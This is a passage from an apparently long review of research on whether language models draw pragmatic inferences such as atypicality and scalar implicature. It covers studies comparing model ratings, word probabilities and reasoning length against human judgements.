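They took the situations from ATOMIC, an existing collection of everyday events, and had GPT-4o write the typical events. GPT-4o then checked each pair with 27 yes-or-no questions, mainly to ensure the event was very likely but not guaranteed. For example, "Linda listens" is a suitable continuation of "Mary gives Linda advice", but "Linda has a party" is unsuitable after "Mary arrives at Linda's party" because Mary could not arrive unless Linda was having a party. GPT-4o also wrote most of the less typical events,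 which a researcher checked and corrected. The resulting collection also includes the events from the original 24 stories.

Chi and colleagues asked 330 people how likely each event was in general. People rated the typical event as more likely than the other one in 80% of the new situations. But in only 36% of them, at least two of three people called the typical event likely and at least two called the other unlikely. The researchers kept these situations, along with 17 of the original 24, in a smaller collection of 858 called EventTypGold.

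They used 450 of these situations to test for inferences. In each one, two people with rare names talk about a friend, for example "Anahita thanked her boss." The speaker then stops, adds "She meant it.", or adds "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" The rare names make it less likely that a model has seen the exact sentences before. People and models then rated how likely it is in general that Anahita means it when she thanks her boss, choosing from "Very Unlikely", "Unlikely", "Likely" and "Very Likely".

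The four answers correspond to scores from 1 to 4, and the strength of an inference is the average rating without the remark minus the average rating with it. A positive difference indicates an atypicality inference, and a negative difference indicates a typicality inference.

### How people responded to the dialogues

The human data consist of 13,500 ratings from people who passed a test of 18 questions about implied meanings and everyday situations. Only 57% of the 1,196 people who took it passed, so the results describe people who are fairly good at such inferences.

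Even so, they did not generally draw the atypicality inference from the plain remark. After reading "She meant it.", they tended to rate it more likely that Anahita usually means it. They consistently drew the opposite conclusion, that she usually does not, only after "And hey, guess what". The plain remark raised the ratings of typical events by 0.66 in log-odds, and the emphatic one lowered them by 0.64. Changes in log-odds measure how far the answers shifted towards the likely or unlikely end of the scale.

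People say "guess what" before surprising news, so the phrase might lower people's estimates even if the remark is not redundant. The less typical events help test this. "She was in tears" raised estimates by 1.86 when stated plainly and by 1.34 after "guess what". Adding the phrase led to ratings about 0.5 lower than the plain remark did for less typical events, and 1.3 lower for typical ones. Part of the effect seems to come from the phrase itself, but the larger part depends on how typical the event is, as expected if people are responding to the redundancy.

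Chi and colleagues also found that the inference was stronger when it was unflattering to the person. Anahita is insincere if she usually doesn't mean her thanks, but usually thanking her boss somewhere other than the boss's office doesn't reflect badly on her. After "guess what", the ratings of typical events fell by 0.81 in unflattering cases and by 0.54 in the others.

This result is less certain than its reported significance suggests. The regression table lists p < 0.001 for every effect, including one with a z value of −0.06, which cannot be right. The z value for the stronger effect of "guess what" in unflattering situations is 2.53, so p should be about 0.01. There is also no clear evidence that the increase was specific to typical events (z = 0.92), although only the remark about the typical event would be unflattering.

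### Which models drew the inference

Chi and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, from five families by asking them the same questions they asked people. The models either chose an answer directly or reasoned step by step first. Each one answered every question 20 times, except the two versions of GPT-5.4, which answered 10 times. Another eight configurations used surprisal instead of answers, for a total of 28 configurations.

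Every model that answered questions made a significant typicality inference about the less typical events. The table shows which ones also made a significant atypicality inference about typical events after "guess what".

| | Answering directly | Reasoning first | Stronger in unflattering cases when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
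| Olmo 3 32B | No | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 30B | No | No | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | No | No | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 7B | No | No | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | No | – |
| Qwen3 8B | No | No | – |

Only six of the 28 configurations, those marked "Yes" in the first two columns, showed both kinds of inference. Four of these were large models that reasoned before answering. The two Qwen models might do better with their built-in reasoning, which Chi and colleagues switched off so that all the open models would reason the same way.

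A significant result means that a model's ratings reliably moved in the expected direction across many situations. They may still have moved less than people's, and the model may not have drawn the inference in most cases.

The models' results may also have a simpler explanation. A model might raise its rating whenever the text states that something happened and lower it whenever the text contains "guess what". Ratings of typical events are already near the top of the scale and can mostly only fall, while ratings of less typical events are near the bottom and can mostly only rise. Such a model could show both inferences without being sensitive to redundancy.

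One step-by-step response from Llama 3.1 70B fits this explanation. The model wrote that the tone of the conversation "suggests surprise", implying that Anahita does not typically mean her thanks, and answered "Very Unlikely". It did not mention that people usually mean it when they thank someone. One example is weak evidence, and people might also rely partly on tone, so a better test would vary whether the remark is redundant. If the dialogue first established that Anahita rarely means her thanks, "guess what, she meant it" would be informative. A model that responds to redundancy should then give about the same estimate of how often she means her thanks as it would without the remark.

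### Agreement about ordinary events

Recognizing that a remark is redundant requires knowing that the event was expected, so Chi and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's when the question was about people in general. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 with reasoning was the only configuration to score above 0.4 for both typical events (0.43) and less typical ones (0.51).

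Chi and colleagues conclude that models mostly do not share people's knowledge of which events are typical. The figures may exaggerate the gap, because kappa can be low even when two judges usually agree. For example, if each judge calls 90% of events likely, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33. People probably called most of the typical events likely, which could have lowered kappa for those events in particular.

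Chi and colleagues also checked whether each model gave the same answers about a named friend, before any remark, as about people in general. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave consistent answers for more than 80% of both kinds of event. People were much more consistent, but the researchers had chosen the situations because people gave clear answers to the general question. This removed many cases in which people might have wavered, but not the cases in which the models might.

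Still, an unstable estimate is a problem for any test of this inference. If a model's answer changes when "someone" in the question is replaced with "Anahita", some of the change after a remark may also come from the wording. Chi and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing dialogues that differed only in the remark.

Configurations that agreed more with people about ordinary events also drew more inferences of both kinds. This agreement accounted for about 24% of the variation between configurations, so knowledge of events seems to help but doesn't explain most of the differences. The 28 configurations include several versions of the same models, so the relationship is less certain than it would be with 28 separate models.

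### Was the 2024 result a failure?

People in Chi and colleagues' experiment raised their typicality estimates after a remark made without emphasis, much as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 had done in 2024. These older models might therefore have been making the same typicality inference that many people make from such remarks.

This defence only partly works, because the remarks in 2024 were emphatic. Kurch and colleagues used exclamation marks, and people who read the same stories with the same punctuation lowered their estimates by 13 points. The models' mistake may have been to treat emphatic remarks as plain ones. Testing them on the version with full stops would have shown whether the exclamation marks affected their estimates.

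It is also unclear how people normally respond to a plain remark. A plain remark lowered estimates by 5 points in Kravtchenko and Demberg's experiment but raised them in Chi and colleagues'. Chi and colleagues suggest that the longer stories drew attention to what is typical by mentioning the characters' habits. The stories also made it plausible that everyone in the conversation knew the person's habits, which made the remark more clearly redundant.

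Another possible reason is that the events in the new dialogues were less predictable. Before the original experiment, Kravtchenko and Demberg checked that people gave every habitual event an average rating of at least 78 out of 100. An event could enter EventTypGold as typical if two out of three people merely called it "Likely". Mentioning an event that happens about two-thirds of the time is still informative. This explanation would fit Kravtchenko and Demberg's finding that the inference weakens as events become less habitual. Researchers could separate these explanations by presenting the 17 original events in EventTypGold both as full stories and as short dialogues.

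The results for models conflict less than they first appear to. In the 2024 study, models had to give a rating before explaining it, which is most similar to answering directly in the later experiment. Nine of the ten newer models, including GPT-5.4, also failed to draw the atypicality inference when they answered directly, even after "guess what". The most closely matched models across the two studies are Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B failed when it answered directly but succeeded when it reasoned first.

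The 2024 failure still seems to hold for direct answers, but not for every model that reasons first. The models that succeeded may have done so because "guess what" led them to expect something unusual. An exclamation mark is a much weaker hint, and Chi and colleagues did not test one without the phrase.

### When nothing announces the news

Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, studied how models respond to stronger and weaker hints that something newsworthy is coming. They asked GPT-5 and two Qwen models to reason about how expected a detail was in its context, then rate it from 0 to 100. For example, it is normally odd for Mary to dig a hole with a fork, but less so if the text has introduced her as a surprising person who never does things the way you'd expect. They did not test redundant remarks, for which they still cite the 2024 result.

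After this introduction, the models' ratings for "fork" improved relative to those for "shovel", which shows that the models took the description of Mary into account. Liu and colleagues measured the change from ratings without the introduction, so the models may still have expected a shovel more than a fork.

The models did not show this pattern when the only hint was that someone had chosen to send a message. In one of these items, Joe texts Amanda the price of some socks. People don't usually text each other the price of socks unless the price is notable, so an unusually high price should fit the conversation better than an ordinary one. No model's ratings for the surprising details improved relative to its ratings for the ordinary ones.

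Liu and colleagues also used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to classify 760 summaries of the models' reasoning about surprising details. In 56% of the summaries for text-message conversations, the reasoning either gave no sign of expecting something surprising or took the context to suggest something ordinary, compared with 6% for the stories that introduced Mary as a surprising person.

A plain "She ate there" is the same kind of weak hint as Joe's message. No phrase marks Mary's meal as unusual, so the hearer has to ask why David mentioned it at all. The models in both 2026 studies did better when the text signaled that something surprising was coming, through a description of Mary in one study and "guess what" in the other.

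## What word probabilities show

Most of the experiments on "some" and on Mary's restaurant visit ask a model questions, so a model could fail them because it handles the questions badly. Its word probabilities might still reflect an expectation that speech is informative. If writers avoid telling readers what they already know, their text will contain few redundant sentences, and a model trained to predict that text should learn that such sentences are rare.

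### Traces of entailment in text

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this idea into a mathematical proof. They imagined a body of text whose writers weigh information against effort, much like the speaker in the RSA model. The probability that such a writer produces the text z when the world is in state w is

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α × I(z; w) − c(z))

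where I(z; w) is the information that z gives a reader about w, and c(z) is the cost of writing it. A sentence that follows from what the writer has already said gives no further information.

Suppose a writer has just written "I have two cats" and could add "I have a cat". The addition would be exactly as useless as writing "I have a cat" twice in a row. Only the cost matters in both cases, so the writer should be equally reluctant to add the sentence instead of stopping. For any two sentences x and y, Merrill and colleagues proved that x entails y if and only if

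p(x, then y) / p(x, then end) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then end)

If y told the reader something new, as "One is orange" would after "I have two cats", the left side would be larger. A later correction added that rare pairs of nearly contradictory sentences can also satisfy the equation. Because the equation contains only the probabilities of texts, anyone who knew these perfectly could work out which sentences entail which without knowing what any of them meant.

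This knowledge would be part of what a model needs for scalar implicature, since a hearer has to know that "all" is stronger than "some" before ruling out "all". BERT's confusion of "or" with "and" shows that a model can lack such knowledge. But knowing that "all" entails "some" is not enough to conclude "not all" when someone says "some".

Applying the equation by counting sentences would take too much text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that sentences of four words would require about ten billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and that sentences of ten words would require ten million times as much text. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the equation also needs the probability of a sentence immediately repeated. Such repetitions are so rare that getting them wrong adds very little to a model's training loss. The method did work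 to some extent in a toy language with seven utterances and three possible worlds, where simulated writers followed the theory exactly.

### Redundancy in real text

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the equation on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. They took the logarithm of both sides and subtracted the right from the left. The resulting score should be near zero when x entails y and higher when it does not. They computed it for large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled.

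The scores distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, and models that predicted text better were generally better at this too. Contrary to the prediction, entailed sentences had higher scores than the others, so the models treated them as relatively likely continuations. The pattern was similar when Merrill and colleagues left out contradictions, which writers avoid for a different reason. It also held for sentences with "all" and "some", but sentences with "and" and "or" followed the prediction.

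Merrill and colleagues tested whether real writers are more redundant than the theory assumes by searching several collections of text for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. They used two automatic classifiers, kept only the cases where both agreed, and removed mistakes by hand. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles.

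The theory predicts far lower percentages than these. Suppose a writer could always replace a redundant sentence with an equally long one that carries 10 nats of information (about 14 bits), a modest amount for a sentence. Under the theory, the writer would choose the redundant sentence at most about once in 22,000 times. Real writers did so roughly 50 to 400 times as often.

About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something, often for emphasis. One reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one review listed everything wrong with some oysters and ended by saying the writer was disappointed in them.

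Writers might repeat themselves in case readers miss something, and Kravtchenko and Demberg explained emphasis the same way. Merrill and colleagues tested this by repeating the first sentence of each pair several times, so that a reader could hardly miss it. The scores still went in the wrong direction. Merrill and colleagues favor another explanation, in which the earlier sentences make a conclusion easier to take in, so it takes less effort to state. This doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently.

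Language models' tendency to copy may also be partly responsible, since an entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence before it. The baseline Merrill and colleagues used accounted for sentence length but not for shared words.

Either way, training on this text would probably not teach a model to treat every redundant sentence as a fault. That fits what Kurch and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4 about redundancy. Its answers often mentioned that the speaker wanted to emphasize or clarify something. But the corpus study doesn't cover remarks like the one about Mary, because "Mary went to a restaurant" does not entail that she ate. Writers could frequently sum up their arguments and still seldom mention that someone ate at a restaurant.

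### Measuring probabilities and asking questions

In 2023, many researchers were asking language models questions about language and inferring from the answers what the models lacked. Hu and Levy (2023) objected in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that a model may answer wrongly either because it lacks the knowledge or because it cannot report knowledge it has.

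For example, a researcher can make a direct measurement by giving a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The researcher can instead quote the same words in a metalinguistic prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered such questions perfectly would give the same probabilities with both methods.

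Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), and judge whether sentences were good English. Direct measurements of probability were nearly always at least as accurate as the models' answers to prompts. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the wording of the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

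By this argument, the models that failed to lower their ratings of how often Mary eats might have encoded the right expectation without being able to express it in their ratings. Chi and colleagues' surprisal measurements don't support this idea. None of their eight surprisal configurations showed both the typicality and the atypicality inference, whereas several models showed both when they answered questions after reasoning step by step.

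Results from larger models have also weakened the case for preferring probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probabilities gave better results than questions for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but worse results for models at or above that size. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they agreed only weakly about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25.

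Song and colleagues found no evidence that models consult their own word probabilities when they answer questions about grammar. They compared pairs of nearly identical models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of the other model in the pair. A model's answers reflect real knowledge of grammar, but apparently not the same knowledge that it uses to predict words.

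Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a case in which probabilities miss much of what some larger models can do. The test used emphasis that changes a sentence's meaning. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" means that she gave the teacher nothing else, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" means that nobody else got one. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized, each with a context that makes one of them appropriate. All 17 models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, gave the appropriate sentence the higher probability more often than chance. When asked to choose between the two sentences, the small models did worse, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better.

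Pasternak suggests that models rarely write words in capitals or bold type without a reason, so both sentences are improbable and the comparison is noisy. In a second experiment, strings of random symbols marked the emphasis. Accuracy fell under both methods, but proportionally more for probabilities, as expected if this explanation is right.

The same problem could affect redundant remarks, which people also rarely write. Pasternak compares probabilities to language production and answers to comprehension, and treats the two as complementary. On this view, a model's answers are more direct evidence of whether it draws an implicature, since drawing one is part of comprehension. Its probabilities are more useful for showing what it expects a speaker to say, and a hearer needs those expectations too.

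### Expecting the stronger term

A hearer who takes "some" to mean "not all" must think that the speaker might have said "all". Hu, Levy and colleagues proposed in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) that this explains why people draw some scalar implicatures much more often than others. If someone says that a movie was good, a listener is more likely to think of "amazing" than of "funny", and so is more likely to conclude that it wasn't amazing than that it wasn't funny.

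To estimate such expectations, Hu and colleagues wrote out the contrast in full and measured the surprisal of the stronger term. For "big" and "enormous", they gave the model "The elephant is big, but not" and measured how surprising "enormous" was as the next word. People should draw the implicature more often when surprisal is low.

They also considered that a listener might have an idea in mind instead of a particular word. After "big, but not", GPT-2 gave its highest probability to "huge". Someone who expects "huge" will probably agree that the elephant is not enormous, even if the word "enormous" had not occurred to them. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated a second measure from many candidate words:

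concept surprisal = −log [ Σ P(a) × sim(a) / Σ sim(a) ]

Here P(a) is the probability of the candidate a after "but not", and sim(a) is how close a is in meaning to the stronger term people were asked about. The result is low if any words with a similar meaning are likely.

Hu and colleagues first studied how uses of "some" differ, using Degen's ratings of 1,363 sentences from telephone conversations. People heard a strong suggestion of "not all" in "I like some country music", but little in "to appreciate some of the things that we have here". The surprisal of "all" under BERT correlated with these ratings at −0.400, and the concept measure at −0.432. When they added both measures to the features Degen had already identified, such as the phrase "some of the", only the concept measure improved the predictions.

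Hu and colleagues then used GPT-2 to predict differences between scales, with 148 pairs of words from four earlier experiments. The surprisal of the particular word reliably predicted these differences in only one of the four experiments. The concept measure did so in three, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.42. The exception was van Tiel and colleagues' experiment, which had only 28 participants and supplied 39 scales for the analysis.

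A correlation of −0.43 means the measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the remaining variation may have little to do with alternatives. For example, almost anyone would say that "The movie started at 2:30" implies that it did not finish at 2:30, because movies take time.

These results support a theory about people, and Hu and colleagues used the models mainly to estimate what people expect. They divide a scalar implicature into two steps, finding the alternatives and then ruling them out, and say that their findings mostly concern the first step. GPT-2 only had to supply the word being ruled out, because the text it was given already included "but not", which signals that the speaker is ruling something out.

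A model can therefore predict which inferences people draw even if it doesn't draw them itself. Earlier researchers used counts of phrases like "big but not enormous" for a similar purpose, and counting phrases doesn't require interpreting them. To show that a model draws the inference, researchers would have to leave out "but not" and test whether a sentence with "some" lowers the probability the model gives to statements that are true only if the same sentence with "all" is true.

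### Sixty scales and two ways of measuring

Cho's study of small Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models, which used both direct measurements and prompts, came closer to this test. GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences for each of 60 scales. For the direct measurement, Cho gave a model a sentence such as "The movie is good" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". Cho counted a more likely negative continuation as an implicature.

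The direct measurements usually showed fewer implicatures than the prompts did, especially for Qwen2. However, they are biased against the implicature, because the negative sentence is one word longer and each additional word lowers a sentence's probability. A prior-only control, which measures the probability of both sentences without the context, would help. If reading that the movie is good makes "The movie is not excellent" more likely relative to "The movie is excellent", the difference in length cannot explain the change.

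Direct measurements and answers also agreed poorly about which items carried an implicature. Their correlations were typically between 0.10 and 0.25, and some were negative.

People draw the inference far more readily for some scales than for others, so Cho also looked for such differences in the models. The table shows how steeply the rate of implicatures fell from the scales that invite the inference most to those that invite it least. Zero means the rate was the same for every scale, and Cho regards values between about −1 and −2 as a gradual decline. Each cell covers three model sizes, and the cells for questions also cover three wordings.

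| | Direct probabilities | Judging one conclusion | Choosing between two conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | −1.17 to −1.90 | −0.25 to −2.37 | −1.15 to −2.28 |
| Qwen2 | −0.28 to −0.31 | −0.54 to −2.25 | 0 to −1.91 |

When the Qwen2 models chose between two conclusions, eight of the nine values were zero or nearly zero. A model that picks "not excellent" for almost every item, or for almost none, can show little difference between scales. The flat results for Qwen2 may therefore reflect its extreme scores under these two methods more than any insensitivity to the scales. A tendency to choose the first option would also produce flat results.

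The steeper declines are also hard to interpret. Cho ordered the scales by their tendency to trigger the inference, but it is unclear from the description whether that order came from human judgements. If it came from a model's own answers, the line could only slope downward.

These models are also small and old. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, and its Small and Large versions have 80 million and 780 million parameters. Qwen2 dates from 2024, and the largest version Cho tested has 7 billion. Both Pasternak and Song et al. found that larger models answer questions about language much better, so the disagreement between methods may be quite different in current models.

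Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, looked for the same differences in the internal activity of four open models. For 121 scales, Cho compared a model's internal representation of a sentence like "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" with its representations of the versions with "all" and "not all". The representation was rarely closer to the "not all" version, perhaps partly because "some pets" is more similar in form to "all pets". Cho then shifted the representations in the direction from "all" to "not all". Shifting every scale by the same amount made the "not all" reading much more common but erased the differences between scales. Varying the size of the shift by scale preserved part of the original order, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.39.

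Cho takes this as evidence that the models represent such differences internally. But the experimenter used human results to decide how far to shift each scale, and weaker shifts would leave more of the original order in place whatever the models represent.

### Forks and shovels

Word probabilities can also show whether a model expects news when there is reason to expect it. In their study of surprising details, Liu and colleagues compared models with people who had read similar sentences. Mary digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork, and an introduction describes her as either a boring or a surprising person. Liu and colleagues distinguish three effects:

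- Facilitation: "fork" is easier to process if Mary is surprising than if she is boring.
- Inhibition: "shovel" is harder to process if Mary is surprising than if she is boring.
- Reversal: if Mary is surprising, "fork" is easier to process than "shovel".

In *What's new?*, Rohde, Futrell and Lucas (2021) measured how long people took to read each word of this kind of sentence. According to Liu and colleagues, reading times at the end of the sentence were in the direction of all three effects, although not every effect was statistically reliable on its own. People therefore tended to finish the sentence about the fork faster than the one about the shovel when they had reason to expect something unusual.

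Rohde and colleagues also used less explicit cues. "What she was digging the hole with was a ..." signals that the tool is the newsworthy part, and a text message suggests that the sender has something worth saying. Jiang and Filik (2025) later introduced the events as a dream. All of these contexts made surprising details easier to read than ordinary ones by the end of the sentence, although the effect was weakest for dreams.

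Liu and colleagues measured surprisal in nine models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows standardized differences for Llama 3.3 70B at the critical word, such as "fork" or "shovel". A positive number means that the model's surprisal changed in the predicted direction.

| Cue | Facilitation | Inhibition | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is a surprising person | 3.6 | 4.0 | −1.3 |
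| The events are a dream | 1.3 | 0.1 | −9.4 |
| "What she was digging the hole with was ..." | 0.6 | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Text messages | −1.9 | 1.3 | −3.1 |

All nine models showed facilitation with the two explicit cues, the description of Mary and the dream, but none showed a reversal with any cue. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent reversal in the predictions at intermediate stages of the models' processing.

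A model can expect something unusual and still give "shovel" the highest probability. Suppose, for example, that it gives the same probability to each of twenty unusual tools, including a fork.

| | Mary is boring | Mary is surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 80% (0.32 bits) | 20% (2.32 bits) |
| Fork | 1% (6.64 bits) | 4% (4.64 bits) |
| All twenty unusual tools together | 20% | 80% |

When the introduction describes Mary as surprising, this model assigns four times as much probability to an unusual tool as to a shovel. The surprisal of "fork" falls by 2 bits (facilitation), and the surprisal of "shovel" rises by 2 bits (inhibition). But the probability of an unusual tool is divided among twenty words, so "shovel" is still five times as likely as "fork". There is no reversal, even though the model takes the introduction fully into account.

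Real models' completions follow this pattern. Liu and colleagues had models finish sentences such as "In order to dig a hole, she was using a ..." 100 times. When Mary was surprising, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes answered with a bowling ball, a toothpick, a straw or a dog, but "shovel" remained its most frequent answer. The variety of completions, measured as entropy, rose from 1.77 to 2.04 in the models, a change in the right direction but smaller than the rise from 1.62 to 2.56 in people. With the "What she was digging" sentences, neither the variety nor the typicality of the completions changed reliably.

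The lack of a reversal in surprisal is therefore weak evidence that models miss the point of the introduction. People could not have predicted the fork either. For most of the cues, the human effect appeared only at the end of the sentence, after readers had time to see that a fork suited the description of Mary. Surprisal showed no consistent reversal on the later words, but phrases like "yesterday in the afternoon" depend little on the tool, so their probabilities may reveal little.

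The ratings that models gave after reasoning did show a reversal, for every cue except the text messages. The result for the "What she was digging" sentences is shaky, since it varied widely between items and did not recur in a larger set. In 88% of the reasoning summaries for the unusual details in these sentences, the model concluded that the detail did not fit. Liu and colleagues infer that models become sensitive to informativeness by reasoning after reading a sentence, rather than through next-word prediction.

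However, the ratings recorded only how much the introduction changed the models' expectations, so "fork" did not have to overtake "shovel" as it had to for surprisal. The invented model above would pass this easier test, because "fork" gained 2 bits while "shovel" lost 2. Llama 3.3 70B would also pass with a surprising Mary, given its strong facilitation and inhibition. To find out what the reasoning contributed, researchers would need to directly compare the ratings of "fork" and "shovel" after the same introduction.

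## Experiments that vary reasoning time and training

Chi and colleagues found that several models drew the atypicality inference only if they reasoned before answering. By contrast, reasoning tends to weaken the inference from "some" to "not all". In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Some teenagers criticize Guy" and varied how long each model reasoned. After reasoning, most of the models were less likely to conclude that not all teenagers criticize Guy than when they answered at once.

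To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kou and colleagues compared each model with itself at different amounts of reasoning, so its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stayed the same. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one wouldn't do this, because the two have usually had different training. More reasoning should produce more implicatures if drawing them takes effort, but fewer if hearers draw them by default and drop them on reflection.

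### Changing only the reasoning

Most of the sentences with "some" and "or" came from IMPPRES, the dataset that Jeretič and colleagues built. A typical question quotes the speaker and asks whether the model would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" is the literal one.

Each model answered once with its reasoning switched off and once after reasoning until it stopped on its own or reached 8,192 tokens. Qwen3 has a built-in switch that turns reasoning off by putting an empty reasoning trace in the prompt. For models without a switch, Kou and colleagues inserted an empty trace or compared the model's lowest and highest effort settings.

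The main measure, R, is the share of answers that take the pragmatic reading, averaged over all the sentences and leaving out answers that choose neither option. The effect of reasoning is the difference

ΔR = R (full reasoning) − R (no reasoning)

A model that chooses "not all" 60% of the time without reasoning and 20% of the time with it has a ΔR of −40 percentage points. A second measure uses the model's probabilities for the two answers:

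L = log [P(pragmatic answer) / P(literal answer)]

L is zero when the model assigns both answers the same probability, and it can show shifts in probability that are too small to change the answer.

The table gives ΔR for "some", "or" and other scales such as "good" and "excellent". It gives the change in accuracy for indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" An asterisk marks a change that could plausibly be zero.

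| | "Some" | "Or" | Other scales | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5* |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7* | −22.2 | +15.5 | +10.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | −32.9 | +26.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3* | +3.2* |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9* | +41.7 | +10.0 |
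| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* | +20.8 | +2.5* |

Full reasoning reliably lowered how often 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or" or both pragmatically. It raised the rate in four models, changed it in one only when the model had to answer yes or no, and had no reliable effect in five. Some of these results used only 26 to 33 sentences per word, but Kou and colleagues repeated the test on many of the models with 300 sentences per word, and 47 of the 48 changes they tested remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

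Reasoning tended to help with inferences that depend on context. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on a second set of indirect answers and by 22.2 points on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Mary stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. The atypicality inference also depends on context, so the improvement that Chi and colleagues found fits this pattern.

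The results fit neither theory completely. Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 37.2 points more often when Kou and colleagues stopped its reasoning after 128 tokens than when it did not reason. The rate fell below the no-reasoning level only with more than 512 tokens of reasoning. On the longer set of sentences, Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading only 38.8% of the time without reasoning, which is low for a default reading.

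### How the question affects the result

Because "no" was the literal answer to the original question, a model that became more inclined to say "no" would seem to become more literal. Kou and colleagues checked for this by asking instead whether the speaker's remark leaves it open whether the second statement is true, which makes "no" the pragmatic answer. With this question, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's pragmatic rate by 22.7 points, from almost zero. Part of the fall in its pragmatic rate on the original question was therefore due to a shift towards "no".

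They also removed "yes" and "no" from the answer options. The model read the two sentences and decided whether, if the first is true, the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. Reasoning still lowered Qwen3-8B's pragmatic rate, by 34.0 points for "some" and 13.8 for "or". Of the 24 models tested on this version with the longer sets, 21 became more literal on at least one of the two words.

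However, the question in this version is about what must be true, and an implicature is not guaranteed to be true. A hearer who thinks the speaker probably meant "not all" can still correctly answer that the second sentence may be true or false. The fall in this version may mean that models are getting better at logic rather than worse at understanding speakers.

The effect of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the question format. With yes-or-no questions, reasoning raised its pragmatic rate for "some" by 21.2 points. Much of this rise was probably a preference for "yes", because reasoning also made the model say "yes" more often when it had not seen the speaker's sentence. In the three-way choice, reasoning lowered its pragmatic rate for sentences with "some", "or" and words like "may" by 9.7 points. GPT-5 became more literal in both formats, even though reasoning also made it say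 "yes" more often in the control without the speaker's sentence. DeepSeek-V4 became more pragmatic, but Kou and colleagues tested it only with yes-or-no questions. The effect of reasoning may also be weaker in newer models, since more reasoning effort lowered GPT-5.4's pragmatic rate for "or" by 20 points but left its rate for "some" almost unchanged.

IMPPRES contains some pairs in which the "pragmatic" answer is much less natural. In one, a speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to decide whether the speaker believes "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. Someone who reads "some" as "some but not all" should answer yes. But the speaker hasn't implied that the "some" sentence is false, and people often accept such underinformative sentences as true. In the trace that Kou and colleagues reproduce, the model reasons that if all teenagers criticize Guy, then some do,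 and answers no.

Combining different kinds of pairs can hide opposite effects. In Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning lowered the pragmatic rate by 59.7 points when both sentences were negative, but raised it by 56.2 points when a negative sentence came before a positive one. An example of the second kind is "Not all teenagers criticize Guy" followed by "Some teenagers criticize Guy". Inferring the second sentence from the first is a scalar implicature, just like the textbook inference from "some" to "not all". The same breakdown for the other models would show whether reasoning weakens scalar implicature in general or mostly changes the answers to the odder pairs.

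The effect extends beyond IMPPRES. Kou and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B the conversational uses of "some" from ImplicatureX. Without reasoning, it recognized every implicature but only 46.4% of the follow-ups that withdrew one. With full reasoning, it recognized 65.2% of the implicatures and 94.2% of the withdrawals. The answers without reasoning look more like those of a model with a fixed rule that "some" means "not all". With reasoning, the model followed that rule less often and took more account of what the speaker said next.

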